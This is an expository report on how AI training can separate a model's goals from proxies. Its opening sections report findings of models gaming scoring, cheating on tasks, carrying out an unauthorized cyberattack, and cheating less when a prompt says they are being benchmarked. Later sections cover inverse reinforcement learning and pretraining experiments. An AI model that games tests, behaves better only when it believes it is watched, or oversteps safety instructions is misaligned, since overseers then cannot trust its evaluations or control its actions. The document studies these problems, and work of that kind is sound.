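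Training can produce this split between knowledge and conduct even when developers penalize violations. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand. Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose the mission is worth 10 points, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time when it respects a rule and 90% of the time when it breaks the rule. Respecting the rule earns 4 points on average. If the monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 15 points each time, breaking the rule earns an average of 9 − 3 = 6, so training favours breaking it.

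A monitor that caught two violations in five would reverse the result, because breaking the rule would then earn only 3 points. But further training might teach the agent to avoid detection, which would bring the detection rate back down. Baum argues that in such conditions, reward optimization can favour treating a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what the developers intended. An agent that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect the rules only in safety training. It could then explain a rule well in conversation but ignore it during a mission. Baum analyses incentives and does not establish how often real training has this effect.

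In a small experiment from November 2026, a model's conduct depended on whether the prompt described its environment as a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 was able to avoid cheating in many of the runs where it otherwise cheated.

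Good behaviour can be equally misleading about what a model understands. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of simple grid puzzles for testing AI safety into text. Language models often scored well while missing the puzzles' hidden safety aims, and training them directly on the reward widened the gap. Some of the safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task. In other cases, a model pursues the proxy because it cannot achieve the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that cannot yet solve its mathematics problems but earns part of the reward for putting an answer in the required format. It soon formats its answers perfectly but still gets them wrong.

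Recent models also differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, each run five times per model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both companies pretrain their models on enormous amounts of human text, in which cheating is a familiar idea. So large a gap is therefore unlikely to come from a difference in what the two models know about cheating, and more likely to come from a difference in their fine-tuning.

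## What human behaviour leaves open about human aims

Stories about flatterers and frauds separate goals from proxies partly because a narrator explains what each character wanted. Most real behaviour comes with no such explanation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer what people want from what they do, have proved that even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits many different aims. Much of the web is a record of behaviour, so a model can learn human aims from it only if something in the text supplies the missing information about what people wanted.

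### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. It turns the reward into the person's behaviour, or policy, π, so p(R) = π. Anyone who wants to help the person needs to know R but can only observe π.

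Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation would teach the observer nothing. Even then, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner simply produces π whatever reward it receives.

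Three of the pairs that fit are degenerate, meaning that they fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- **A perfect planner that wants exactly what was done.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person did in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it does what the person did.
- **A perverse planner with the reward reversed.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, which is again what the person did.
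- **A planner that ignores the reward.** The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner simply produces the observed behaviour.

If a sensible pairing of planner and reward fits someone's behaviour, the opposite planner with the opposite reward also fits it.

### A blunder at chess

Suppose a chess player makes 4,000 moves over a hundred games. In every position, some moves lose the game and others don't. The player makes a losing move 60 times. At least five explanations of the player's behaviour fit this record.

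| What the player wants | What the planner does with that want | Mistakes by that standard |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Pursues it, but sometimes overlooks a reply | 60 |
| To lose | Works against it, but sometimes slips | 3,940 |
| To make exactly these 4,000 moves | Pursues it perfectly | 0 |
| To avoid exactly these 4,000 moves | Works against it perfectly | 4,000 |
| Nothing | Ignores it | 0 |

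Almost everyone would choose the top row, even though two other rows have no mistakes. They choose it because they already believe that chess players usually want to win and sometimes miss things. The moves themselves do not establish this belief about the player's reward and planner.

Watching the player in new situations helps less than one might expect. We could point out the blunder and offer to let the player take it back. A player who accepts seems to have wanted to win, but the other accounts can explain this too. The player may have wanted to make exactly that blunder and then take it back.

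Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, from the probabilities, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Looking inside Alice's decision process might show which one she has, if the observer could tell which part estimated the cards and which part read Bob's behaviour. Web text rarely contains that kind of information about a human brain.

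### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simplicity isn't enough to infer human aims from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

We can recover the policy from any pair that fits the behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can build each degenerate pair by adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "want exactly this", so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also takes only a short instruction, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as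 well as its length does not solve this problem.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner in the sensible pair would have to reproduce such differences.

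This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for human behaviour may use them, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Simplicity would still not favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones or over its own reversal.

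We could use the same trick in physics by supposing that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that later happened. A sceptic might reply that this would make simplicity useless in physics, but physicists can also reject many bad theories because they make wrong predictions about new experiments. All the planner-reward pairs that fit a complete policy make the same predictions about the person, even in hypothetical situations, yet they disagree about what would help that person. For example, a system might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they really like the products, when the advertisements may instead have overridden what they wanted.

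Language models face this problem because, like Wentworth's molecular simulation, they could predict what people do without a usable concept of what they want.

### What remains open when the planner is known

An observer who knows both a person's irrationality and their behaviour cannot always deduce their preferences, although *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) says they could. If a planner's behaviour does not depend on the reward, the observer can learn nothing about the reward from it, and even a well-behaved planner leaves some of the reward undetermined.

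*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much about the reward remains undetermined when the observer has unlimited data and the right model of the planner. If the planner is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often, its behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change that leave the behaviour the same.

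One is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. If s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the situation that results, it turns the reward R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives a number to each situation and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9. We add 90 points for starting a task and subtract 100 for finishing it one step later. At the start, the later loss is worth 90 points, so the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. But if a more patient AI pursued the altered reward with γ at 0.99, the later loss would be worth 99 points. The AI would refuse any task otherwise worth less than 9.

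The other change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Suppose a gardener buys mixed seed every spring, and each seed is equally likely to become a poppy or a cornflower. If the purchases show that a seed is worth 5 points on average, the gardener may value both flowers at 5, or one at 20 and the other at −10. The gardener would behave the same way in each case until a shop sold the two kinds separately.

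Neither change matters if the AI acts in the environment where it learned the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they study, including noisily rational behaviour, then provide enough information to find the best policy. Error-free comparisons between short stretches of behaviour are an exception. They show which stretch is better but not by how much, which can be too little information when outcomes are uncertain.

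A reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may not be reliable in another. If an action's consequences change, a reward that fitted all the old behaviour can assign that action any average value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a slight change in the environment or the discount factor can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows. In their example, an agent moves around a slippery grid and often slides diagonally. Two rewards agree there, but once the floor stops being slippery, one favours going right and the other left. Changing only where the agent starts is safe, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

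Web text is much better suited to solving this problem than that of the unknown planner. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to narrow the possible rewards, and the web describes people in a very wide range of circumstances. Somewhere on the web, for example, gardeners discuss buying poppies on their own. This variety helps less with circumstances that no one has yet faced, such as choices that only a new technology makes possible.

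These results also depend on having the right planner. Skalse and Abate find that a noisily rational model can still identify the best actions if the person is always more likely to take the best action than any other. A chess player who always overlooks the same kind of checkmate doesn't meet this condition. An observer using the model would conclude that the player didn't mind losing that way. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. But with a correct model of the irrationality, people's mistakes provide extra information about what they want.

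### What people say they want

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices are not enough to determine their patience, rewards and beliefs all at once, so researchers have to add assumptions. In one case, they assume that a server in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, then infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices.

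Human text supplies many assumptions of this kind. After the game, our chess player may write, "I completely missed the rook," which shows that the player wanted to win and that the planner failed. Regret, apologies and excuses often show both the aim and the failure in the same way. People also share a folk psychology, a set of everyday beliefs about how wants lead to actions. They expect others to try to get what they want, to overlook things when tired and to be annoyed when they fail.

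Formally, speech is also behaviour, so a player who wanted to do exactly what they did also wanted to write what they wrote. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a more general version. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but the best action differs between them. Any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however much similar material the archive contains. Reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds, but the observer needs some reason to think they are reliable.

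In ordinary cases, this assumption is reasonable and greatly narrows the range of possible aims. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. A language model can learn them from text that uses them. To predict chess commentary, it has to assign a much higher probability to "he overlooked the rook" than to "he wanted to lose his queen".

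This also weakens the argument from simplicity, since a model that already knows folk psychology needs little extra information to pick out the sensible pair. Folk psychology also favours explaining an action by a want rather than its opposite, because it assumes that people's actions tend to bring about what they want. The degenerate pairs are therefore poor explanations of how people talk about one another in text, even though they still fit everything people do.

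This reply depends on people being sincere when they say they made a mistake. A player who has taken a bribe to lose will also claim to have missed the rook, and an employee who skipped a dull meeting may say that they forgot it. Such excuses are plausible because honest mistakes are common. Text sometimes exposes the lie, but often no correction follows.

It also assumes that people know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the values people report change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook some of their own biases. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model trained on all these statements needs a way to distinguish the ones that reveal what a person wants,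 and folk psychology provides no single method for doing so.

Even when people agree, their folk psychology can be wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using nearly 10,000 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the gamble that paid more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

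Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from 47 examples of their choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices, so the model matched human judgement, including this mistake. If someone buys lottery tickets because they misjudge the odds, an observer who assumes they are rational may conclude that they enjoy the risk. Newer models may predict people's gambles better, but training on human interpretations still favours reproducing their errors.

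An observer who can intervene has more evidence than one who only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among options and may misperceive the results. For example, a diner might recognize 80% of good meals but mistake 20% of bad meals for good ones. If 90% of a restaurant's meals are good, 74% will seem good to this diner. An observer who sees only where the diner eats cannot distinguish this diner from one who judges every meal correctly at a restaurant where 74% of meals are good, however long the record.

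Biechy and colleagues prove that a test can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer arranges a run of bad meals at a restaurant. An unbiased diner stops going, while a biased diner who is already confident enough in the restaurant explains the meals away and keeps coming back. The same test can fail for a fixed misperception like the one above. A model cannot arrange such tests during pretraining, but restaurant reviewers often say how good their meals were, which the observer in the theorem never learns.

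Some disputes about motives remain unresolved even with plenty of testimony. Suppose someone gives to charity publicly but never checks whether the money does any good. They may care about the poor and be bad at helping them, or they may want other people to think they care. The second explanation is simpler, but many people would still accept the first. Human text contains both interpretations, from admirers and cynics, and the donor's testimony can't show which is right because both kinds of donor say they care about the poor.

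## How pretraining affects which goal fine-tuning picks

Human text contains two explanations of the donor who never checks what the money does, and a model trained on it can use either. Fine-tuning examples can similarly fit both a goal of truth and a goal of approval (goal-environment ambiguity), in which case the learning method's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Pretraining could therefore lead a model to the intended goal even when no fine-tuning example favours it. It could also lead the model to a wrong goal, such as behaving like a human character from web text.

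### What fine-tuning leaves untouched

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out exactly when starting weights matter in logistic regression, a very simple learning method. Each example consists of a list of numbers x, its features, and a label y, which is 1 or −1. The model has one weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A high score means that the label is probably 1. Training lowers the loss

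L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))),

where the sum runs over the fine-tuning examples. Pretraining enters only through the weights at the start, w_init.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size η, one step is

w_new = w + η Σ yx / (1 + e^(y(w·x))).

Each step therefore changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If a direction is perpendicular to all of these inputs, the weights' component in that direction keeps its starting value.

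This leftover part has no effect on training. Its product with any training input is zero, so it changes neither the scores nor the loss, and the rest of the weights move exactly as they would without it.

They also end up in the same place from any start. Within the directions that the inputs cover, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches if its steps are small enough. Putting these facts together gives Theorem 4.1:

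final weights = w* + r.

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and r is the part of w_init that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. Pretraining can therefore affect the model's output only on inputs outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs.

The theorem assumes that the inputs leave at least one direction uncovered, since otherwise r is zero, and that the loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, because doubling those weights would always lower the loss.

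### A true report that the reviewer would reject

Suppose a model learns to label company reports as acceptable or unacceptable from two features. The first is 1 if the report is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if a reviewer would approve the report and −1 if not. The two features agree in every fine-tuning example, so the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The correct label is "acceptable" for (1, 1) and "unacceptable" for (−1, −1), but a clerk enters the wrong label 10% of the time.

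The model fits these data best when it gives the usual label a probability of 90%, which requires the two weights to add up to ln 9, or about 2.2. The examples fix this sum but leave the difference between the weights at its starting value. The table shows the results from three starting points.

| Starting weights (truth, approval) | Weights after fine-tuning | Probability of "acceptable" for a true report that the reviewer would reject |
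|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.1, 1.1) | 50% |
| (2, 0) | (2.1, 0.1) | 88% |
| (0, 2) | (0.1, 2.1) | 12% |

All three models have the same loss and give the same answers on every fine-tuning example. They differ only on reports where the true answer is not the one that wins approval, and those differences come entirely from their starting weights.

Which feature fine-tuning favors depends on the difference between the two starting weights, not their size. A model that starts at (3, 3) relies heavily on both features, but it ends up at (1.1, 1.1), just like the model that started with both weights at zero. If pretraining strengthens the concepts of truth and approval equally, fine-tuning still favors neither. This is the arithmetic behind the objection to Barnett that pretraining also makes the grader's approval easier to specify.

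The theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks, which have several layers and can change their features during fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that is simple enough to solve. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training arrives at the one with the lowest total penalty, and a feature that pretraining relied on can carry a smaller penalty. Pretraining can therefore still affect which solution fine-tuning picks in this network, but only in some settings. Depending on the scale of each layer's initial weights before pretraining, fine-tuning may reuse the pretrained features or ignore them completely. The more fine-tuning depends on pretraining, the less it can learn new features.

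### Knowing a feature and preferring it

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pretraining on text leads a model to favor one rule when two fit the training data equally well. The researchers fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two groups. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Sentences in the second group had neither property. A model could get every training example right by learning either the grammatical rule about the main verb or the superficial rule about the word "the". The researchers then tested the models on sentences that had one property without the other.

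They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones, such as sentence length or title-style capitals, to make 20 ambiguous tasks. They used 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They pretrained 12 of these, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth was the public version, whose pretraining text they estimated at about 30 billion words.

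Control tasks tested whether the models could use each feature when nothing competed with it. The models could use most features almost perfectly, even after very little pretraining. The exceptions were two grammatical features, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. The main results exclude runs that failed the relevant control, so they compare features that the models had learned.

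On the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words usually followed the superficial rule. Only the public RoBERTa preferred the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often used the superficial one. So the models learned the features early but preferred the grammatical ones only after far more text. In terms of the reports example, most of the models started fine-tuning with both features well represented but with more weight on the wrong one.

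Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences for which the two rules gave different labels, and labeled them by the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these examples to learn the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of separating examples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Incomplete even at 1% |
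| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

In one task, ten separating examples among 10,000 were enough for the public RoBERTa to choose the grammatical feature over the superficial one, whereas the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed a hundred. The choice also depended on the superficial feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without separating examples, but they strongly preferred capitalization to grammar. When the presence of "the" predicted the label perfectly, the public RoBERTa usually relied instead on something as abstract as the form of the main verb.

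This is good evidence that ordinary text, without any reward, can change which of two equally successful rules a model learns. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The public RoBERTa's training text included news and other web pages that the smaller collections lacked, so the number of words may not explain the whole difference. Grammar is also a favourable case, because it helps to predict nearly every sentence. The difference between truth and approval matters for prediction much less often, and when it does, both concepts are useful.

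*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests behaviour closer to what developers care about. The researchers pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Including more positive discussion of AI improved the models' scores on alignment tests, and the improvement persisted after fine-tuning on example answers and on preferences between answers. The experiment did not compare a goal with a proxy that fitted the same fine-tuning data, so it does not show how far pretraining can determine which of the two a model learns.

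### When the examples favour the proxy

In the reports example, truth and approval agreed throughout fine-tuning. Suppose instead that they sometimes disagree and that every label is correct. The model cannot observe the truth directly and has to judge from the evidence. Its reading of the evidence matches the label in 80% of cases, and the reviewer's verdict matches it in 90%. If their errors are independent, the model's reading and the reviewer's verdict disagree in about a quarter of the examples.

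These disagreements cover the direction that fine-tuning previously left unchanged, so the theorem's result no longer depends on the starting weights or the amount of pretraining. The model ends up with a weight of about 1.4 on the evidence and 2.2 on approval, because approval was the better predictor in fine-tuning. When the evidence suggests that a report is true but the reviewer rejects it, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of only 31%. If it later works with a less careful reviewer, it will often follow that reviewer's mistakes.

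Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for neural networks that classify images. They distinguish two ways the world can differ from the fine-tuning data. Suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the proportions are later reversed, every picture still looks like one the model has seen, but the background is now misleading. If later pictures are taken at night, the pictures themselves are unfamiliar.

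The researchers measured what pretraining adds using effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a pretrained model is on the altered pictures than models trained from scratch that do equally well on ordinary ones. If both kinds of model score 80% on ordinary pictures, but the pretrained model scores 65% on the altered ones and the others score 60%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

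In the clearest test of a proxy, researchers tinted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Half of the fine-tuning photographs had a colour specific to their class and the other half had a random colour, while all the test photographs had random colours. Two pretrained models, fine-tuned in several ways, had almost no effective robustness and relied on the colour about as much as a model trained from scratch. The same pretrained models did much better than the baseline when only the test pictures were tinted, or when the test pictures were turned upside down. Pretraining helped with unfamiliar inputs but hardly at all with a proxy that the fine-tuning data favoured.

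A larger study compared 55 pretrained models with a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models were far more robust on a set of sketches. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs much like the original, the highest effective robustness of any model was 1.80 percentage points. This low figure is weaker evidence about proxies than the tint experiment, because the researchers suspect that the newer photographs are just harder to classify. Still, scale alone did not provide much robustness on ImageNet-V2, even for the largest model, which had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned pictures.

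Some of the models could already classify the pictures before fine-tuning, and these stayed robust to the misleading tint only if fine-tuning was very light, with small steps or few passes through the data. But light fine-tuning left them less accurate on both the ordinary and the altered pictures. Developers usually fine-tune until performance on the task stops improving, which is when the starting point has the least effect.

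Changing the fine-tuning data worked much better. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model that learns to recognize blond hair can use gender as a proxy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. A pretrained model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then built a set of 64 pictures, made up of 32 photographs of women and 32 copies edited to change only the hair colour. The same pretrained model was more robust after fine-tuning on these 64 pictures than after fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

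Pretraining still mattered, since models trained from scratch needed many more of the edited pictures to reach similar accuracy. The small set also contained no men, yet the pretrained model generalized from women to men better than the other models did. It could learn well from a narrow set of examples as long as those examples did not reward using the proxy.

### What a few counterexamples can do

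*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that seems more hopeful. In the task it studies, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training set, a second sentence that repeats words from the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by counting shared words. This rule fails for a pair such as "The lawyer who met the judge left" and "The judge left", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first doesn't imply the second.

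On a test made up of such misleading pairs, a model without pretraining got 50% right, no better than guessing. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 62.5%, and the larger version of RoBERTa scored 77%. Pretraining seemed to have taught the models to ignore a proxy that fine-tuning favoured.

But the fine-tuning data did include some counterexamples. Among 393,000 pairs, Tu and colleagues found 727 in which the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When they removed 6.4% of the training data, taking out pairs that broke the rule and starting with those that shared the most words, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on the test. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The pretrained models had generalized from a small number of counterexamples, and without them they did about as badly as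 models trained from scratch.

A second task needed more counterexamples than the data contained. Models had to decide whether two questions had the same meaning, and questions with exactly the same words usually did. Only 247 of 364,000 training pairs broke this pattern. On a test of misleading pairs, the smaller BERT scored 36%, below the 41% of a model without pretraining, and none of the pretrained models scored above 43%. These pairs are harder to learn from because the questions are longer and often differ only in the order of two words. Models trained directly on nearly 12,000 of them struggled to reach 90%, while every model quickly reached 100% when trained on the misleading pairs from the first task.

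Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on the misleading ones kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary pairs stops improving would miss most of this gain. Longer training had also helped in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

Tu and colleagues also trained models on other sets of sentence pairs at the same time, which raised the smaller BERT's score on the misleading questions from 36% to 46%. The score fell back to 38% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the training questions, but removing the 727 counterexamples from one of the other sets made little difference. The additional sentence pairs had made the relevant counterexamples more useful but could not replace them.

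### Why these results agree

In the experiments without separating examples, both rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, so Warstadt's models kept the preference they had from pretraining. The tint experiment had plenty of separating examples, but the colour still helped classify pictures that were hard to recognize. Training therefore gave weight to the colour regardless of the model's initial preference.

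A few correct counterexamples have an intermediate effect. In the reports example, suppose that truth and approval agree in 99% of the examples and that in the other 1% the label follows the truth, apart from the clerk's usual errors. If training runs to the end, the weights reach (2.2, 0) from any start, just as they would if truth and approval differed in 50% of the examples. But the difference between the weights changes only in response to that 1%, so it changes a hundred times more slowly than if every example separated the two. A model that starts at (2, 0) is already close to the final weights, while one that starts at (0, 2) may still give approval more weight than truth when training stops. This is why more pretraining could reduce the number of separating examples that Warstadt's models needed.

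This small model leaves out another benefit of pretraining, which is that it gives a neural network features for recognizing what one counterexample has in common with others. The 727 pairs helped BERT because it already represented enough grammar to generalize from them to new sentences, while a network trained from scratch could learn little from so few.

Pretraining made no difference when half of the pictures had a random colour, but it did when only 0.2% of the sentence pairs broke the rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that when counterexamples are plentiful, a model trained from scratch can learn from them too, so pretraining has no advantage. Rare counterexamples, they suggest, are almost like unfamiliar inputs, which pretraining helps models handle. Their data fit this explanation, because pretrained models were somewhat more robust when only 10% of the pictures had a random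 colour.

For a goal such as truthfulness, these findings mean that a lean towards truth from pretraining helps most when the fine-tuning examples do not separate truth from approval, or when a few do and the grader labels them correctly. If the grader labels those few incorrectly, the same calculation applies in the opposite direction, with the weights moving slowly towards (0, 2.2) and pretraining only delaying the result. Good pretrained features could even make the problem worse by helping the model generalize from a few mistaken labels to all the cases where the grader can be fooled.

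### Proxies that come from pretraining

BERT, RoBERTa and the image models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, and none was an assistant. Later studies of larger models have found the same problem, and also that pretraining can be the source of the proxy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention an early case from image recognition. A model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task unrelated to them, while a model trained from scratch on that task was not sensitive to them.

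*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) studied a task in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the ordinary version, the rules fit common sense. An "anti-sense" version kept the logic but swapped the terms to make the rules implausible, as if every cat were a reptile. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o got 85% right on the ordinary version and 67% on the anti-sense version, where guessing would give 50%. The model's knowledge of the world served as a proxy for what followed from the premises. Letting it reason in writing first raised the anti-sense score to 80%.

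Ordinary fine-tuning did not solve this. Gui and Ji trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 90% of the available examples, all from the common-sense version. It answered every common-sense question correctly but only 58% of the anti-sense ones. Plausibility and logic agreed in all the training examples, so the fine-tuning data favoured neither, and pretraining led the model to rely on plausibility.

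Their remedy is to have a second model replace each event or category in a question with a letter, chosen at random each time, in both the training examples and the test questions. The small model can then no longer use plausibility to predict the answer. It got about 84% of the anti-sense questions right with only 100 such examples, and about 92% with the full set. As in the experiment with 64 photographs, a few examples without the proxy worked better than many with it. On a second benchmark about cause and effect, where common sense was already a poor guide, the method helped when there were few examples but had no clear advantage with the full set.

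The method works because Gui and Ji knew that names are irrelevant to logic. They cite a proof that no method can tell a cause from a correlate in such data without additional information like this. The information is easy to supply for logic, where names can be replaced with random letters, but nobody knows how to randomize human approval while leaving what people intended unchanged.

Models that handle both pictures and text had similar trouble in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025). They were 31 to 50 percentage points less accurate on pictures with a misleading feature than on pictures without one, and changing the prompt did not fix this. Fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading pictures helped, even with kinds of misleading feature that were not in the set, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell somewhat as the share of misleading ones rose. Because the benefit extended to new proxies,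 this result is more encouraging than Tu and colleagues'. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that spurious correlations in the training data made language models worse at recalling facts and at admitting when they did not know something. Models with a billion parameters were no less affected than models with 100 million.

Another approach tries to keep fine-tuning from relying on a correlate. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) observes that fine-tuning updates cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes a task learnable from parts that merely accompany it. When developers train a coding model on insecure code, for example, it may start to give harmful answers about ethics or history. The method lets the model keep using what it learned in pretraining but stops it from developing new reliance on the accompanying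 factor. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all misaligned answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task. Because the method protects the preferences a model brings from pretraining, its results depend on how good those preferences are.

### The same text with different outcomes

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* that chance, as well as pretraining text, plays a large part in a model's starting preference. They pretrained 278 small language models on the same data with the same method, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples.

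The data described an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The models never saw a city's coordinates, only statements such as the distance between two cities, and had to work out the geography from these. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups. A model could answer the fine-tuning questions with either one map of the whole world or two maps that did not fit together, but only a model with one map could be expected to pass the test.

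The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models did no better than models that had never had the chance to form a joint map. The usual measures, pretraining loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of question, would not have revealed this. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalized best. The typical model got 89% right on new questions of the kind it had practised, whether or not it could answer the mixed ones.

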